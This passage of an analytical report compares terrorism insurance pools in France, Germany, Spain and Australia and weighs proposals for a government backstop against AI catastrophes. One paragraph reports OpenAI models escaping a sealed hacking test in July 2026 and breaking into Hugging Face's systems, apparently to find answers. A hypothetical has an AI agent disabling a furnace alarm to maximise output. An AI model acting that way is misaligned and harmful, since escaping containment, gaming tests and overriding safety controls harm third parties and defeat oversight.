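To date, paying after an attack would have been by far the cheapest option. If the German government had itself paid every claim that Extremus has paid since 2002, it would have spent about €0.7 million. But it would have given up the fee that, according to Schernberg, Germany charges for its guarantee, and companies would have had no policy to show their lenders. Schernberg describes government aid after disasters as typically slow, insufficient and unpredictable, and a company can't easily borrow against a payment whose size parliament will decide later.

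Stapf told WTW that the ministry had concluded that keeping Extremus as a specialised insurer was "the most effective way forward". He doesn't say how it measured effectiveness, and he runs the company that the alternatives might have replaced, so his account is better evidence of what the ministry decided than of whether it was right. One likely reason for the decision is that the existing arrangement already provided €2.53 billion of private money to be used before the taxpayer's. A new body would have needed to arrange that again, and Extremus had no costly failure for the ministry to fix.

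### Australia's regular reviews

Australia's reviews assess the scheme against its original purpose, which was to operate only while terrorism cover was "commercially unavailable on reasonable terms" (Australian Treasury, 2021).

Australian Treasury's *Terrorism Insurance Act Review 2021* examined whether the market was still failing, whether the scheme's administration remained appropriate, and whether the scheme should cover cyber terrorism that causes physical damage. It concluded, as the five earlier reviews had, that the scheme should continue. The government released the review in December 2021 and kept the scheme. In 2026, WTW still listed computer crime among the exclusions, and ARPC reported that no extension of cover was under consideration.

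After the 2015 review of the scheme, the government introduced the present postcode tiers and issued new rules on how much risk insurers retain. The rules put three of the review's recommendations into effect, with minor changes after consulting the industry (Australian Government (2017)). The law used to require a review every three years but now allows up to five years between reviews (Regulation Tomorrow, *Government announces review of the Terrorism and Cyclone Insurance Act 2003* (2025)).

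The government announced the next review on 30 September 2025, the first statutory review to cover the cyclone pool as well. Australian Treasury's *Terms of reference* (2025) included whether the terrorism pool is needed and how much it pays the government. The consultation also covered the claims process and whether the scheme should have its own actuary, according to Insurance News. The consultation closed on 12 November, and the Treasury planned to use the responses in a final report (Australian Treasury, 2025).

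The Australian scheme is unlikely to fail the test that the government set for it. As long as insurers can buy reinsurance backed by an A$10 billion guarantee, private reinsurers have little reason to develop a substitute, so reviewers find that private cover is still scarce. The reviewers also consult insurers who benefit from the scheme. Schernberg observes that temporary state guarantees often become permanent, partly because the industry is uncertain about their future and presses for extensions.

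A more informative test would be to make insurers bear slightly more of the risk every few years and see whether they still offered cover at a reasonable price. Schernberg reports that Pool Re and the American terrorism programme have returned risk to private insurers in this way.

### The Geneva Association's framework

Schernberg compares 14 public-private insurance programmes in nine countries, including all four schemes. In her framework, a programme succeeds if cover is available, affordable and widely bought. It also has to stay within four limits, which she calls guardrails:

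- **Fiscal:** the programme shouldn't place an excessive or open-ended burden on the state.
- **Market:** it shouldn't drive out private insurers or dull competition.
- **Social:** vulnerable people should be able to afford cover, and the public should see the distribution of costs as fair.
- **Operational:** it should pay quickly and adapt as risks change.

These aims can conflict, as the arguments over unlimited guarantees and flat prices show.

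Schernberg divides the programmes into two types. "Market stabilisers" restore cover after private insurers withdraw, and rely mainly on a state guarantee. "Coverage expanders" are meant to get more people insured, usually by combining a guarantee with compulsory cover or prices that favour those most at risk. She places GAREAT, Extremus and ARPC's terrorism pool among the stabilisers and the Consorcio among the expanders. ARPC's cyclone pool is also an expander.

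Schernberg says that participation in stabilisers is often voluntary and that prices are often based on risk. Extremus fits that description well, but GAREAT and ARPC don't. Under French law, every fire policy includes terrorism cover, and most insurers must cede large risks to GAREAT. Schernberg's own comparison lists both GAREAT and ARPC's terrorism pool as having "solidarity pricing", in which lower-risk customers subsidise others. Her grouping reflects why governments wanted these schemes more accurately than how the schemes work.

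Schernberg argues that stabilisers leave gaps because customers can decline the cover. The Geneva Association (2026) gives the example of Britain, where only 4 percent of small businesses have terrorism insurance. Germany has had a similar problem, but France and Australia don't, because their laws attach terrorism cover to policies that businesses already buy. Compulsory inclusion explains the difference in uptake better than her two types do.

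Schernberg doesn't give the schemes individual scores. The next table applies her tests to their main features.

| Test | GAREAT | Extremus | ARPC's terrorism pool | The Consorcio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake | Nearly all firms with fire insurance | About 2.5% of eligible firms in 2004 | Most insured commercial property | Most insured property |
| Fiscal | No limit on the state's cost | Limited to €5.98bn a year | Limited to A$10bn | No limit, but a large reserve |
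| Market | Buys €2.3bn of private cover | Buys €2.5bn of private cover | Buys A$2bn of private cover | Leaves almost no private market |
| Social | Same rates everywhere | Rates vary with risk | Three broad tiers | Same rates everywhere |
| Operational | Has paid only small claims | Has paid one notable claim | Has paid no claims | Paid about three-quarters of the Valencia money within a year |

The Consorcio has by far the strongest record of paying claims. Its uptake is also high, although Schernberg's figure of 90 to 95 percent for France, Spain and New Zealand looks too high for Spain if it refers to all homes, since only about 80 percent of Spanish homes have insurance. On the fiscal test, she lists the Spanish guarantee as unlimited but says the state would recover its costs after a disaster, which would make the guarantee more like a loan than France's is.

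Schernberg credits reserves and private reinsurance with keeping the terrorism schemes from drawing on their state guarantees. This is right for the Consorcio, whose reserve paid for the Valencia floods, but doubtful for GAREAT, Extremus and ARPC, whose reinsurers have never had to pay for an attack. Their guarantees have gone unused because no attack has been large enough to need them.

The market test also calls for some caution, because the Geneva Association represents companies that would gain from a larger role for private insurance. Schernberg criticises the Consorcio for leaving little room for innovation or other ways of pricing. That is a real drawback, but a family in Valencia probably cares more about whether the cover is cheap and pays promptly.

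Schernberg's most useful criticism is that many programmes share losses without doing enough to reduce them. Since 2022, Pool Re has tried to do both by giving businesses a 10 percent discount for three years if they adopt security measures that its assessment tool recommends. Schernberg acknowledges that solid evidence for such incentives is rare. For floods, she recommends prices that reflect the risk, with separate subsidies for people who can't afford them. Spain, which charges a flat rate, would find it hard to switch to such a system. The United States tried to restore risk-based prices for flood insurance in 2012, but Congress rolled back the reform after a political backlash.

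## What proposals for an AI backstop ask of the state

American insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, as they excluded terrorism after 2001, though no AI catastrophe has happened yet. More than 60 insurance groups filed AI exclusions with state regulators in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper by Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. By April, regulators had reportedly approved more than 80 percent of such requests. Several proposals would have the government cover the largest losses instead.

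### Why insurers are limiting cover

An approved exclusion lets an insurer leave AI out of a policy but doesn't oblige it to. AIG says it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Many existing policies don't mention AI at all, so they may cover AI losses that the insurer never charged for. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this "silent" cover accounts for more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision. Terrorism was covered in much the same way before September 2001.

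Some of the exclusions are very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley filed wording that would remove cover for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A shop could lose its cover for an ordinary accident if a customer slipped on a wet floor and blamed the software that scheduled the cleaners.

Specialist insurers sell AI policies, but with low limits. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million. OpenAI has reportedly obtained about $300 million of cover. Its rival Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times that amount, to settle a copyright case, and is paying from its own funds.

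Insurers are cautious partly because they can't tell what a typical claim will cost. CSIS gives examples ranging from C$812 for Air Canada, whose chatbot invented a refund policy, to Anthropic's copyright settlement. It attributes these to the same kind of failure, which is unconvincing because a copyright claim has little in common with a wrong answer about refunds. Still, an insurer that covered "AI" in general would have to price both. Insurers also can't easily see which models a customer uses or how carefully the customer checks the output, which invites adverse selection.

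A more serious problem is that thousands of customers could claim at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. If an insurer covers 10,000 firms for $1 million each, and 3,000 of them use the same model, one faulty update could produce $3 billion of claims in a week. An insurer can avoid covering too many warehouses around one port, but firms in different cities and industries may all depend on one model without the insurer knowing.

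*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, based on insurers' public statements. It found products that cover invented answers and declining model performance, but none that covers losses accumulating across many insurers' customers. The paper argues that nobody would pay a premium high enough to cover the largest possible loss. A model failure also has no obvious scale of severity, unlike a storm, whose strength insurers can measure.

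### Four proposals

CSIS proposes a government layer above private insurance and money from the AI industry, as do Trout and colleagues. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes a similar system with a different middle layer. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, would have the state insure AI developers directly.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who has the cover | When the state pays | What the state gets |
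|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout and colleagues | Developers and investors, then the state | Developers of leading models | When losses exceed the private layers | Premiums, security rules and disclosure |
| CSIS | Insurers and industry, then the state | Insured businesses and their insurers | After an official certifies a model failure with losses above a threshold | Private money pays first, and businesses adopt AI faster |
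| Stetler | Private insurers, an industry pool, then the state | Developers of leading models | After rare, extreme losses | Influence over safety practices, and information |
| Trout (2024) | Developers through fees, and the state | Developers of models above a set size | After a disaster for which a developer is liable | Fees, risk estimates and safety research |

The proposals aren't independent. Cristian Trout is the lead author of one and the sole author of another, and the CSIS paper takes some of its figures from the report by Trout and colleagues. Some of the people and organisations behind the proposals also have an interest in the outcome. Trout now works for AIUC, which would gain from a larger market for AI insurance. The nonprofit Fathom paid for the CSIS paper, which recommends a system of licensed AI auditors that Fathom developed. The arguments may still be right, but the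 proposals' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

### A government layer above private money

Trout and colleagues expect private markets to cover, with difficulty, AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. For larger ones, they suggest combining several sources of money, starting with a mutual (a not-for-profit insurer owned by its customers). The leading AI developers would insure each other, so each would lose money if another was careless. This would give them a reason to inspect one another and share the cost of safety research.

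Catastrophe bonds would probably add only a little money from investors. They provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover, and investors know far less than developers about what could go wrong with a model. The government would cover losses above these layers. In return, it could charge premiums and require developers to meet security standards and disclose more about their systems. It could also give insurers information that no private company can produce, such as summary scores from classified tests of whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Trout and colleagues leave the detailed design to a later paper.

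CSIS recommends a similar structure. Both proposals take it from the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents. Under that law, insurers pay about the first $500 million, nuclear operators jointly pay about the next $13 billion, and the government provides a backstop. CSIS says an AI version might start with $500 million of private cover, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions. If the industry fund covered losses up to a total of $20 billion, a $60 billion loss would cost insurers $0.5 billion, the industry $19.5 billion and the state $40 billion.

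The industry layer would be harder to fund for AI than for nuclear power. Roughly 100 American reactors would share $13 billion, or about $130 million each. Five AI developers sharing $19.5 billion would owe $3.9 billion each, and if the disaster bankrupted the one responsible, the other four would owe almost $4.9 billion each. A much larger group could share the cost if businesses that use AI also paid in, but those businesses have less control over how safe the models are.

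CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop in stages. The government would first build a database of AI incidents, with anonymous voluntary reports for routine failures and compulsory ones for severe failures in areas such as healthcare. State and federal officials would meanwhile work out which AI losses American businesses can't insure. Congress could then use the database and the officials' findings to set the backstop's terms.

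The law would define the kind of model failure it covers, set the total loss above which the government pays, and name the official who certifies the event. CSIS warns that vague terms could lead to years of litigation. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion in losses. Its insurers said an exclusion for acts of war applied, and the two sides did not settle until January 2024.

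CSIS argues that if private insurers can cope by themselves, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. This is too optimistic, because a guarantee can change what companies do before it pays anything. ARPC, for example, bought less reinsurance because it had a guarantee. CSIS's recommendation also includes no fee for the backstop, whereas Australia charges for its guarantee.

Stetler would require the developers of the most capable models to buy private liability insurance. An industry pool would pay for recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and the federal government would reinsure the rare, extreme ones. The nuclear operators' joint layer is mainly meant to reduce the state's bill for a very large loss, but a pool designed for recurring losses might do little to reduce it. The state would gain influence over safety, though, because it could set conditions for joining and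 change them as the technology developed. Stetler also expects the system to detect new threats earlier.

### State insurance for developers

Trout's 2024 scheme would require any developer training a model with more than a set amount of computing power to join and pay the government a fee for each training run. It involves no private insurers. Developers alone would be legally responsible for the disasters the scheme covers, so a hospital using a model, for example, wouldn't need to buy this cover.

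The fee would depend on the estimated risk. Trout criticises the US nuclear programme for basing its fee on a plant's maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to run the plant more safely once they had built it. GAREAT and ARPC have a similar problem, since neither charges less for a well-guarded building.

The government would estimate the risk by regularly surveying independent experts and AI developers. It might ask how likely a model trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause a particular disaster within a given time. Developers would be tempted to say the risk is low, so Trout suggests paying respondents according to the "Bayesian Truth Serum", a scoring method that rewards answers that prove more common than respondents predicted.

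Suppose 40 percent of respondents put the risk above 1 in 1,000, but respondents had predicted on average that only 20 percent would. That answer is twice as common as predicted, and its basic score is the logarithm of this ratio, about 0.69. The other answer came from 60 percent of respondents, but the average prediction was 80 percent, so it scores about −0.29. People who hold a view tend to expect others to underestimate how common it is. An honest answer therefore gives the best expected score, as long as most other people are honest too. As a further safeguard, the government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

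The method may lead experts to reveal what they know, but it can't produce knowledge that nobody has. Honest experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the chance that a training run will cause a disaster, and the fair fee would differ by the same factor. If the disaster would cost $500 billion, the fair fee is $500 million at a 1-in-1,000 chance and $50 million at a 1-in-10,000 chance.

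Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, with public money going mainly to projects that several developers support. The government would set each project's total budget using a formula called quadratic financing, which adds up the square roots of the developers' contributions and squares the result. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, of which the government would pay $12 million. If a single developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing.

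The scheme also covers disasters that could end humanity, though Trout acknowledges that neither governments nor developers could be held to account after one. The fee acts as a tax that makes dangerous training runs more expensive in the case of these risks, and as an insurance premium for smaller disasters. Trout wants the programme either to expire or to transfer more of the risk to private companies over time.

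### Asking for less than a guarantee

The state could also require insurance without providing any. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) suggests requiring a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named kinds of catastrophe. They couldn't meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), argues that requiring insurance would also prevent adverse selection among developers.

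Trout's discussions with insurers suggest that a few hundred million dollars of cover, probably not much more than $500 million, might be available for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. By comparison, ARPC paid about 2.5 percent for its 2025 reinsurance. Trout therefore expects developers would have to form a mutual. If they refused, the government could force insurers to provide the cover through a joint pool, at a higher price.

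*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) asks only for an annual exercise like the one the US Treasury runs for its terrorism insurance programme. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and makes insurers estimate their losses. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. An estimate for an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion.

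The whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run, so an AI version of the exercise should be cheap. It could show how much insurers would lose if one widely used model failed, which would help in choosing the threshold for a backstop, though it wouldn't show how often a catastrophe would happen.

### American precedents

The proposals draw mostly on American law. CSIS names Price-Anderson, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act and Britain's Pool Re. Trout's 2024 paper uses the US nuclear and terrorism programmes. Neither mentions GAREAT, Extremus, the Consorcio or ARPC, but Trout's paper cites a 2006 paper by Michel-Kerjan and Pedell that compares American and German terrorism cover. Trout and colleagues rely mainly on Price-Anderson for the government's layer. Stetler names both American laws, along with crop insurance, flood reinsurance and medical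 malpractice.

CSIS explains why the nuclear model doesn't fit AI very well. Reactors are at known sites, one agency regulates them, and an accident at one plant is a single local event. A faulty model could cause losses at thousands of firms that have no regulator in common. Terrorism insurance is a closer fit in that respect, because one attack can damage many policyholders' property, but it requires an attacker with a motive, and a faulty update has none.

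An AI system can break into a company's computers without any person choosing the target. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models that were supposed to be taking a hacking test in a sealed environment escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, apparently to find the answers. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI under which it could claim, so a backstop that covered only a developer's customers would exclude victims like it.

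### The case against a backstop

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". They argue that existing policies provide silent cover for AI losses that they neither name nor exclude, and that policies written specifically for AI will grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance also began with small, narrow policies and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

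Some evidence supports their view. In June 2026, the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy without government help. Cyber insurers have also survived events that hit many customers at once. Trout reports that NotPetya cost insurers about $3 billion, and that a faulty 2024 software update from the security company CrowdStrike cost them between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Neither caused a large rise in cyber premiums. The CrowdStrike failure closely resembles the AI failure that insurers fear, because one supplier's mistake stopped computers at many unrelated firms.

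NotPetya is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of its cost fell on policies that weren't meant to cover cyberattacks. Both losses were also far smaller than the tens of billions a backstop would be meant to cover. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* notes that an extreme AI catastrophe could exceed any single insurer's capital and strain reinsurers as well.

Others doubt that existing cover is adequate even for smaller losses. Kenneally (2026) finds in *Artificial Insurance* that the most relevant cyber and technology policies still leave businesses exposed to significant harm from AI. EconoFact notes that older policies may already have covered many of the risks in the new AI policies, so growth in AI insurance may partly be relabelling. CSIS adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. Abraham and Sharkey could well be right about most AI claims even if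 the largest losses remain uninsured.

Another objection is that a backstop would subsidise the AI industry and make it less careful. Trout and colleagues call the US terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. Leung and colleagues compared six ways to deal with the failure of a widely used model, from contracts with the model's supplier to a pool of reinsurers, and judged that a government backstop would create the most moral hazard.

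The objection that a guarantee makes companies less careful is stronger for AI than for terrorism. Terrorists plan the attack on an insured factory, but an AI developer itself decides how thoroughly to test a model before releasing it. If the state pays for everything above $20 billion, the developer saves nothing by preventing losses above that amount. However, a developer that would go bankrupt at $20 billion has little financial reason to worry about larger losses even without a guarantee. Charging such a company a risk-based fee for the guarantee could make it more careful, because it would pay for the danger in advance.

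Covering the businesses that use AI creates less moral hazard, since a hospital can't repair the model it buys. But the hospital can still choose whether to depend on a single supplier, so insurers could reward customers that keep a tested second model ready.

The main reply to the subsidy objection is that governments already insure the AI industry without charging for it. Trout and colleagues argue that governments cannot credibly promise to refuse help after a disaster, so they may as well collect premiums and set conditions beforehand. This is a good argument for a guarantee that the state charges for, but a much weaker one for a free guarantee, which would make a likely bailout certain.

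Supporters of a backstop also disagree about when to act. CSIS says a backstop would be "authorized in the dark" if Congress approved it before it had loss data. Trout and colleagues want to prepare earlier, because the withdrawal of terrorism cover after September 11 halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. Incident reports should help insurers price ordinary AI claims within a few years, but, as with terrorism, insurers may never be able to use them to estimate how often to expect a catastrophe.

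## How each design would handle an AI catastrophe

The four schemes were not designed for AI, but they would already cover some of the damage that AI systems could cause. Coverage currently depends mostly on whether terrorists were involved and whether there was physical damage.

### Three invented losses

Suppose a political group uses an AI system to break into the control software of a power grid. The attack destroys eight large transformers, which cost €200 million to replace, and leaves a city without electricity for two weeks. Local firms lose €3 billion of income. The Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber intelligence agency, thinks AI "almost certainly" helps attackers work faster and on a larger scale.

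GAREAT covers physical damage from cyber attacks, so it should reimburse the insurer of the transformers. The Consorcio told WTW that it can cover some cyber losses "if attributed to a terrorist attack", so it would probably pay for them too. Neither would pay the firms that lost power, because the attack didn't damage their property. Each of these two schemes would therefore cover only about 6 percent of the €3.2 billion loss. Extremus would pay for the transformers if the grid operator were a customer, and would pay its other customers for lost income up to a low limit.

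Spanish victims might also lose cover if the hackers worked for a foreign government, because Spain excludes damage from armed conflict. Sánchez Gil (2023) argues that this exclusion comes from the law itself, so an insurer presumably couldn't waive it. It isn't clear whether a peacetime hacking operation counts as armed conflict.

ARPC would probably pay nothing, because its scheme excludes losses from computer crime, as the Australian Treasury explains. In Insurance News' *Mind the gap* (2020), Christopher Wallace, then ARPC's chief executive, described a similar case, in which someone causes a fire by tampering with a building's control system. He believed the exclusion would prevent the scheme from paying. No court has tested that view, and ARPC has since said only that such an attack "may not be covered".

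Suppose a chemical company lets an AI agent run a furnace and tells it to maximise output. The agent switches off an alarm that keeps interrupting production, the furnace overheats, and a fire destroys the €400 million factory. None of the four schemes would pay, because nobody had a terrorist motive and the Consorcio doesn't cover ordinary fires. Even if the agent had left a political message, the German scheme still wouldn't pay, because its definition of terrorism requires an act by "persons or groups of persons".

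The factory's ordinary fire insurer should pay, unless the policy excludes AI. Private insurers can cope with one fire of this size, but they would find it much harder if the same agent ran 200 factories and made the same mistake in all of them. Such accidents deserve as much attention as attacks. Human error and system failures often disrupt infrastructure as badly as deliberate attacks, according to the *Critical Infrastructure Annual Risk Review 2025* from the Australian government's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC).

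Finally, suppose 20,000 firms use the same AI model to process orders and payments. An update makes the model corrupt their records, and they stop trading for a week while they find out which records are wrong. They lose an average of €200,000 each, or €4 billion in total. No scheme would pay, since there was no attack and no physical damage. Some firms might have cyber policies that cover the failure of a supplier, but Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures of AI model providers for now, because too many customers could claim at once.

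| Loss | GAREAT | Extremus | The Consorcio | ARPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid attack: transformers | Yes | Yes, if the operator is a customer | Probably; unclear if a foreign state is responsible | Probably not; wording untested |
| Grid attack: income of firms without power | No | Customers only, up to a low limit | No | Probably not; wording untested |
| Factory fire | No | No | No | No |
| Model fault | No | No | No | No |

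### What the schemes' operators have said

ARPC has worried about the gap in its cyber cover for years. It commissioned research from the OECD and the University of Cambridge. When ARPC announced the results, Wallace said that Australian commercial property insurance didn't cover physical damage from cyber terrorism either. A business fully insured against a bombing could therefore have no cover if a hacker caused the same damage.

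The Treasury kept the exclusion in its 2021 review because it found no clear market failure, considered the risk low, and judged that terrorist groups lacked the technical skill for such an attack. It also said that "not all risks can or should be insured", according to Insurance News' *ARPC review rejects cyber extension*.

ARPC (2024) later argued that physical cyber attacks were increasing and that the know-how was becoming easier to get. Using modelling, it estimated that a large attack on facilities in a single Australian town could cost more than A$10 billion in damage and lost income, according to Insurance News' *Terror pool warns of cyber gap as attack threat grows*. The review's point about technical skill now looks like its weakest reason, because a capable AI system can supply much of the skill that a terrorist group lacks. Yet the Treasury's 2025 consultation on the terrorism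 pool included no question about whether to keep the exclusion. The government has since said only that the Treasury will report "in due course", according to Insurance News.

In Germany, Stapf told WTW that Extremus could expand its mandate to cover cyber threats. But Extremus, GAREAT and ARPC all told WTW that they weren't considering any new cover.

The operators have said much less about AI itself. WTW's survey discusses AI as a tool for attackers, including those who want to make chemical or biological weapons. None of the four schemes' answers mentions accidental losses caused by AI systems.

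### Changes every design would need

A scheme for AI catastrophes would have to pay for losses regardless of motive, as ARPC's cyclone pool does. But there would be no equivalent of the weather bureau to announce that an AI failure had begun. The developer will often be the first to know that something has gone wrong and may prefer to keep quiet. An official body would need access to the developer's records to decide whether one fault had caused the losses.

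The body's decision on how many events occurred could change the state's payment by billions of euros. Suppose a fault passes unnoticed through three versions of a model, and each version causes €10 billion of losses. A state guarantee of €10 billion per event would pay €10 billion if the losses count as one event and €30 billion if they count as three. An annual limit, like Germany's, would avoid much of the dispute over how to count events.

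The scheme would also need to cover lost income without physical damage, or it would pay nothing for the model fault. It would have to buy reinsurance differently from terrorism schemes. Suppose a reinsurer sells €100 million of cover to each of twenty countries' schemes. A bombing in Paris would cost it €100 million, but a fault in a model used in all twenty countries could cost it €2 billion in the same week. The reinsurer would have to hold much more capital, charge more or sell less cover, so the state would probably start paying at a lower level of loss than it does for terrorism.

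AI catastrophes may be insurable despite the lack of a claims record. CSIS notes that generative AI fails three of the nine criteria in the Berliner framework, which insurers use to judge whether a risk is insurable. The three concern the largest possible loss, the frequency of losses, and what insurers can find out about their customers. Terrorism does badly on at least the first two, and the four schemes insure it anyway. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use the results of performance tests in place of some of the missing claims data. Insurers can test an AI model many times before setting a price, which isn't possible with terrorism. These tests are better at measuring routine errors than the risk of rare disasters, but they would at least help insurers rank models by risk.

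### The French form

An AI scheme on the French model would require insurers to include AI cover in business policies and to cede the risk to a pool. The pool's members would pay first, then reinsurers, then the state, with no limit on the state's share.

The duty to cede would be more useful for AI than for terrorism. A single insurer can't tell how much of the economy depends on one model, but a pool that received nearly every policy could. If insurers had to report which model each customer relied on most, the pool might discover that 40 percent of the income it insured depended on one model. It could then charge more for relying on that model, or warn the government. The pool would have few developers to track, because a handful supply most of the market.

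However, France would have to extend the duty to small policies, because insurers now cede few smaller properties to GAREAT and a fault in an AI model could hurt thousands of small firms at once.

The unlimited state layer is harder to defend. Terrorists can destroy only what people have built, and the value of a country's buildings changes slowly, but the income that depends on AI can grow much faster. Trout and colleagues report that businesses' spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025. If dependence on AI grew at anything close to that rate, the state's exposure could multiply within a few years without any new decision by parliament. GAREAT's threshold for large risks has risen by only 40 percent since 2010.

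GAREAT would also need to change its practice of returning unspent premium. Reinsurers would offer less cover for AI, so the pool would need more savings of its own.

### The German form

A German-style scheme would be a specialist insurer that sold optional AI cover to companies, with a limited guarantee that the government renewed every few years. Its main strength would be flexibility. Like Extremus, it would issue its own policies, so it could change the terms of new ones each year without waiting for a change in the law. It could also inspect customers and refuse those with no fallback if their AI system failed.

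A guarantee with an end date makes more sense for AI than for terrorism. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that pace, it would double fifteen times during a five-year guarantee, increasing more than 30,000-fold. That extrapolation is not a reliable forecast, but terms that suit today's systems could be badly out of date before the guarantee ended. The government could promise the amount for five years, so that lenders could rely on it, and revise the list of covered events every year.

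Weak demand would be the main problem with the German design. Few German firms bought terrorism cover even after September 2001, and they may be no more willing to insure against an AI catastrophe, which has never happened. The firms that did buy cover would probably be those that depended most on AI, and they would know more about their own systems than the insurer did.

The German form might work better if it insured AI developers, as Trout's proposed mutual would, instead of the businesses that use AI. He doesn't expect such a mutual to form without a legal requirement, so the cover couldn't stay voluntary.

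Such an insurer couldn't rely on losses averaging out. If five developers each paid €100 million a year, it would take twenty years of premiums to pay for one €10 billion loss. The insurer would be useful mainly for inspecting the developers, and for that it would need plenty of its own money at stake, whereas Extremus keeps very little of the risk itself. Extremus's limit per client would also make little sense for AI developers, since a single developer could easily cause a catastrophe.

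### The Spanish form

Spain could add AI failures to the list of events that the Consorcio covers and pay for them with a small charge on ordinary policies. Adding them would take a new law and a change to the list in BOE's *Real Decreto 300/2004* (2004). The charge would be easier to introduce because the insurance supervisor can set it with a resolution published in BOE, as it did for electric scooters.

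The definition could set a threshold, as the Consorcio does for wind, which it covers above 120 km/h. A model fault might count if it stopped at least 1,000 firms from operating for more than a day. Firms would know in advance what was covered, but a fixed list goes out of date quickly, and the next AI catastrophe might be very different from what the drafters imagined. The Consorcio's old open mandate would have been better suited to unforeseen events but would have led to more disputes.

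The Consorcio would need a new basis for its charge, and turnover or insured income would be fairer than the sum insured. If it charged 0.01 per mille of the sum insured, a warehouse with €20 million of steel would pay €200 a year. An online shop with €50,000 of equipment would pay 50 cents, although a faulty AI model might cost it €1 million.

A charge of 0.01 per mille on the €6.17 trillion of property that the Consorcio covered in 2021 would raise about €62 million a year, so a reserve of €20 billion would take more than 300 years to build. The Consorcio could use its existing reserve in the meantime, but paying for an AI failure could then use up money that flood victims might need.

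Spain's Consorcio de Compensación de Seguros says in a presentation of its principles that it spreads losses between regions, kinds of risk, and years. An AI failure could hit every region on the same day, so spreading losses between regions would do little to help. Spreading them between kinds of risk and between years would still help, because floods are unlikely to coincide with a model fault and a state-backed scheme can recover its costs over decades.

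Claims might also take longer to settle, because loss adjusters can write off a flooded car from photographs but would have no such direct evidence of orders that customers never placed. Rather than assess each firm's loss, the Consorcio could pay a fixed sum for each day a business was unable to trade, based on its income the year before. Some firms would get too much and others too little, but most would get the money while they still needed it.

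### The Australian form

Australia's method seems well suited to a market where insurers are adding AI exclusions to their policies. Parliament could pass a law that overrides those exclusions when a minister declares an AI incident. Insurers could reinsure the resulting liability with ARPC at official rates or keep it.

This would work well for the factory fire, because the owner already has fire insurance and the declaration would remove the one clause that prevented a payout. It would do little for the victims of the model fault, because most business interruption policies pay only after physical damage, and removing an AI exclusion would not change that. Parliament would also have to require insurers to cover lost income without physical damage, which is closer to the French approach. It would need to have the reinsurance ready first, or insurers might stop selling the policies.

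The present Act also depends on the event having a location, because the minister must be satisfied that a terrorist act "has happened in Australia" (Federal Register of Legislation, 2020). A model fault might begin in a data centre in Virginia, so an AI law should use the location of the losses instead.

Official rates could be a strength of the Australian design. ARPC's charges depend on postcodes, and a business can't easily change its location. An AI version could charge the lowest rate to firms whose AI systems only advise staff, a higher rate to firms whose systems act alone but have a tested fallback, and the highest to firms with no fallback. A firm could then lower its rate by preparing for a failure, and the minister could change the rates by direction, without a new act. But the tiers would apply to firms that use AI, so they wouldn't give developers a reason to build safer models.

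### Why developers would have to pay

All four schemes mostly insure the people and businesses that suffer a loss. That makes sense for terrorism and floods, because insurers can't collect premiums from the source of the danger. They could collect them from an AI developer, which has money and can also reduce the danger.

Suppose a developer could spend €50 million on further tests before releasing a model, and the tests would cut the chance of a €20 billion failure in the coming year from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. The expected loss would fall from €200 million to €100 million, so the tests are worth doing. But if the scheme gets its money from a charge on every business policy, the developer pays for the tests and other people get the benefit. The scheme then gives the developer no reason to run them, though it may still do so to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits.

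A fee on developers would change this if it depended on the risk. If the fee equalled the expected loss, the tests would save the developer €100 million. A flat fee would raise money for the scheme without making any model safer. Even with a risk-based fee, the developer might find it cheaper to dispute the risk estimate than to do the tests.

The scheme could instead recover its costs from the developer afterwards. An insurer that pays a claim can normally take over the customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss. For AI, that right may be worth very little because, as CSIS points out, suppliers limit their liability by contract and leave most of the risk with their customers. Suppose 20,000 firms each lose €1 million, and their contracts limit claims to the €10,000 each paid for the model that year. The scheme would pay €20 billion and could recover €200 million, or 1 percent. To recover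 more, it would need a legal right to sue the developer directly, regardless of the contracts' terms.

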